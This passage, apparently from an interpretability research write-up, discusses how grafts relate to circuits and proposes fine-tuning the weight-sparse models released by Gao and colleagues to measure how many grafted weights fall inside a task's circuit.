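A graft makes the same changes for every input. Here, several parts could share the same weights, and the importance values would show which inputs each part matters for. A part could still only switch on computation elsewhere in the model, so one would also have to trace what it reads and how later components use its output.

Weight-sparse models would allow a more direct measurement of the overlap between a graft and a circuit, because every edge in them is a weight. Gao and colleagues have released their models, so someone could fine-tune one on a new task while keeping its zero weights at zero, train a grafting mask, and check how many of the selected weights lie inside the circuit for that task.
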